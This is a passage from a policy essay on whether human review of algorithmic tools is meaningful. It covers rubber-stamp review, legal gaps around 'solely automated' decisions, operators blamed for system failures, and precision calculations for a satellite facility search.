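Frequent disagreement can also be a bad sign, depending on the tool's role. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly shouldn't go into use until its faults are fixed. Green (2021) similarly argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that if officials don't trust an algorithm without many overrides, they should improve it or abandon it. This advice suits recommendations but not searches for something rare, where most flags will be wrong even if the software is good, so passenger units that discard four hits in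 five are using their tool as intended.

Another sign is that reviewers have no independent evidence. They may take the work seriously and still add nothing, like the Detroit witness who had seen only the same video that was used for the software's search. Without an outside check, people may also misjudge how reliable the machine is. Green cites research on live face recognition in London, where police judged matches correct at three times the actual rate.

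A review can also be too short to include the necessary check. No single minimum applies to every tool, since people correctly sorted images of Chinese missile sites in little more than a second each. An agency can instead list the steps the check requires and time them. If opening a second database takes two minutes, reviews logged at 20 seconds can't have included that step.

The last sign is that the system acts when people do nothing. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system called MIDAS that looked for fraud in unemployment benefits. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't monitor. If they didn't respond, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no official involved. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong.

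### What the label changes

Many rules apply only if a machine makes a decision alone or strongly influences it. A tool that only "prioritises" may therefore fall outside the EU's limits on solely automated decisions and the US requirements to test high-impact AI and offer appeals. It may also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements, unless it profiles people.

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that 20 restrict only "solely" automated decisions. Read literally, most of these rules stop applying once any person takes part, so an agency has a reason to add someone who approves everything. Wilson and colleagues worry that people may then be able to find out very little about how an agency decided their case.

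Since February 2026, British law has tried to close this gap by counting a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that a token gesture or rubber stamp isn't enough. But its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), does not cover police or intelligence work, which comes under separate parts of the law.

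The label also draws attention away from the items that the tool never flags. Robert Williams knew that police had arrested him, so he could sue. But if a ranking tool puts a dangerous passenger near the bottom of the list, the people that passenger later harms will probably never learn that the tool existed. In the satellite example, the governments running the two missed facilities would welcome the error. Nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to complain, so the agency has to look for missed items itself.

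The EDPS checklist recommends auditing a sample of both positive and negative outcomes, but a random sample of unflagged sites would probably miss something as rare as these facilities. A better test would be to run images of known facilities through the software and count how many it misses. Even that test could underestimate the share of undeclared sites the software misses, because a government may have disguised them more carefully than the known ones.

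### Who gets the blame

When a system fails, blame often falls on the last person who touched it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology instead, even though the operator had limited control over it.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

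Crootof and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer *John McCain*, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system had let the crew transfer steering between stations without realising it, and the indicator showing which station had control was too small for the helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

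Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. Crootof and colleagues suggest that someone can legitimately be held responsible if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Detroit's detectives had months to find other evidence and the power to look for it. By contrast, the Army targeter who clicked "accept" in Maven could refuse an item but had little idea why the software had marked it. An officer with 20 seconds for each name also lacks time, but can still be blamed for agreeing to work that way.

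In Detroit, the blame was initially placed too low in the hierarchy. Green reports that the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" and not the face recognition, and that the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Green considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible, because they chose to use a tool that the chief himself said was nearly always wrong on its own. The detectives were at fault for building a weak case, and their superiors were at fault for having no rule to stop them.

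The same question applies to Minab. If the Pentagon finds in its report that staff relied too heavily on Maven, it should also establish who told them what Maven checked.

A reviewer's authority also depends on what they can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person who can only stop a process from one who chooses among its final options and one who works with the machine throughout. A commander who can only approve or refuse a finished plan is close to the first position, even if the response is recorded as a decision. Closer involvement gives people more influence but can make errors harder to trace. If an analyst and a language model exchange 20 drafts and the agency doesn't keep them, nobody may be able to tell whether the analyst or the model introduced a mistake.

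Elish's idea concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal liability, and not every automated system produces a scapegoat. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A thorough investigation before anyone assigns blame may therefore protect operators.

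### Do oversight rules legitimise bad tools?

Green goes further, arguing that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In Green's reading, most research finds that people can't reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong. Rules that rely on this judgment falsely reassure the public, let agencies adopt flawed tools, and shift blame to junior staff.

Green's best example is a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, software that estimates how likely defendants are to be arrested again. The state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in the scores but allowed judges to consider them if they also used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But showing judges a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court relied on judges' discretion and so avoided deciding whether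 COMPAS was good enough to change them.

A defender of oversight rules could reply that a named reviewer gives affected people someone to question and hold responsible. Crootof and colleagues note that people can give reasons for a decision, which helps the person affected decide whether and how to contest it. Human review can also reduce errors. In Michigan, the error rate was 44% when a person reviewed the fraud finding, compared with 93% when nobody did. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large. The 44% rate also supports Green, because officials still wrongly accused people in almost half of the cases they reviewed.

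The claim that responsibility deters carelessness is less certain. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes people who face blame whether they ignore the AI or follow it. A reviewer who fears blame may choose whichever error is easier to defend. Deterrence is more plausible for the officials who buy a tool, set its threshold and decide how many cases each reviewer must handle, since they have time to think and can demand test results.

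The nuclear-test analysts show that Green's general conclusion about human oversight is too pessimistic, though Green is right that having a person present proves very little. Green proposes that an agency justify a tool in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. An intelligence service can't publish all of that, but it could submit the evidence to a legislative committee or an inspector general with the power to reject the tool. People would still need a way to appeal to someone who can change the result, though not necessarily the original reviewer.

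### Questions that should fix a tool's role

An agency should first establish what the human reviewer is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes, including correcting errors, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of those affected and slowing the process down. A reviewer meant to correct errors needs independent evidence, while one who must explain the result needs to understand how the tool produced it.

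The agency can then ask how much the machine should settle.

| Question | Favours more automation | Favours a human finding |
|---|---|---|
| What harm does each kind of error do? | A false flag leads to an extra photograph | A false finding leads to an arrest or a strike |
| Can anyone reverse the action? | Officials can cancel it at little cost | Someone may die or be deported |
| How much time is there? | Seconds, as with an incoming missile | Days, as with a suspicious building |
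| Is there independent evidence? | Other sources have already confirmed the result | The score is the only evidence |
| How common is the thing sought? | So common that most outputs are right | So rare that most outputs are wrong |
| Can the affected person contest the result? | Yes, before it takes effect | No, because it is secret or immediate |

Harm and precision can be combined in a simple test. Let *p* be the precision, *B* the harm prevented by acting on a true case, and *H* the harm done by acting on a false one. Acting does more good than harm on average if

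*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *H* ÷ *B* < *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

For an unreviewed satellite flag, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is 18 ÷ 500, or about 1 to 28. Acting is worthwhile only if a mistake does less than a twenty-eighth of the harm that a correct action prevents. Taking another photograph easily meets that condition, but lodging a formal protest probably doesn't.

The test can be used to rule out rash actions, but passing it doesn't make an action lawful. The people who benefit are also often not the people who are harmed. A suspect's family gains nothing from a targeting programme's average success if the programme got their case wrong.

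Green suggests a simpler scheme based on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm can largely take over a decision that needs little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot. In the mixed cases, people should decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. This scheme is useful for a first sorting, but judging secret or irreversible actions requires the questions in the table.

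Once an agency has chosen a tool's role, the software should enforce it. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that staff must be able to reject an output and see which model, data and rules produced it, that serious or ambiguous cases must go to a higher level, and that no output may trigger force by itself. They promote their own design and don't test it, but these requirements would at least make it harder for a recommendation to become an automatic action.

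### The best case for more automation

Human review can also do harm. In the experiments, people often made results worse when the AI was clearly better at the task. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Fewer people might have been held in jail if judges had been unable to override the recommendations. A machine also applies the same threshold throughout a long shift, and engineers can test it on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it.

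Needless checks also delay useful ones. If an analyst spends the morning confirming detections that are right 99.9% of the time, the doubtful ones have to wait. Automating the easy cases could give people enough time to examine the hard ones.

This argument is strongest where errors are reversible, people can appeal, and tests in realistic conditions show that the machine is better. It is also strong when the machine can only prevent harm. For example, software could automatically suspend a strike if a public map shows a school at the target, but a person would have to decide whether to resume it. An enemy could exploit this rule by putting a false school on a map, but a mistaken delay is usually easier to repair than a mistaken strike. The argument does not justify automating a finding such as membership of a secret armed group, because an agency has few confirmed answers to test against.

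### The satellite search after review

The satellite tool flagged 518 sites, of which 18 were undeclared facilities. Suppose a careful reviewer rejects 95% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones, while a lenient reviewer rejects half of the false flags and keeps all the true ones.

| Stage | True sites left | False sites left | Precision | What the agency may say about a site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
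| Before review | 18 | 500 | 3.5% | "Software selected this building for review" |
| After lenient review | 18 | 250 | 7% | "An analyst has not ruled this building out" |
| After careful review | 16 | 25 | 39% | "An analyst found signs of a facility, but it is more likely to be something else" |
| After careful review and a check of other records | 13 | 1 | 91% | "This is very likely to be an undeclared facility" |
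| After an inspection | Depends on the findings | Depends on the findings | Depends on the inspection | "Inspectors found an undeclared facility", where they did |

The fourth row assumes that sales or electricity records point to a facility at 80% of the true sites and 5% of the false ones, and that errors in the records are unrelated to errors in reading the images. The same records would leave about 14 true sites and 12 or 13 false ones after the lenient review, a precision of 54%. Weak review therefore still lowers precision after better evidence arrives, even though both sets of files would accurately record that an analyst had reviewed the site.

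Careful review also discards about two real facilities. The software had already missed two, so the search has now lost about four of the original 20. If missing even one could be disastrous, the agency should keep the rejected sites on file and recheck the most doubtful ones when new images arrive.

The agency could start with the rejection rate to find out which reviewer it has, but the rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is careful. The careful reviewer rejects about 92% of flags and the lenient one about 48%. Someone who rejected 92% at random would have the same rate as the careful reviewer but keep only one or two of the real facilities.

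The agency could tell these reviewers apart by planting test cases, 20 of them known facilities and 20 of them ordinary buildings that the software tends to mistake for facilities. On average, the careful reviewer would keep 18 facilities and one ordinary building, the lenient reviewer would keep all 20 facilities and ten ordinary buildings, and the random reviewer would keep one or two of each.

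The EDPS checklist also recommends recording every override, measuring reaction times, testing staff without the tool and documenting how often reviewers agree. The agreement rate can mislead when nearly every flag is false. Two people who each rejected 92% of the flags at random would agree on about 85% of the sites, compared with about 90% for two careful reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated. The overlap between the sites they keep is more revealing. Of the 41 sites the first reviewer kept, the second would also keep about 16 if both were careful and about three if both were guessing.
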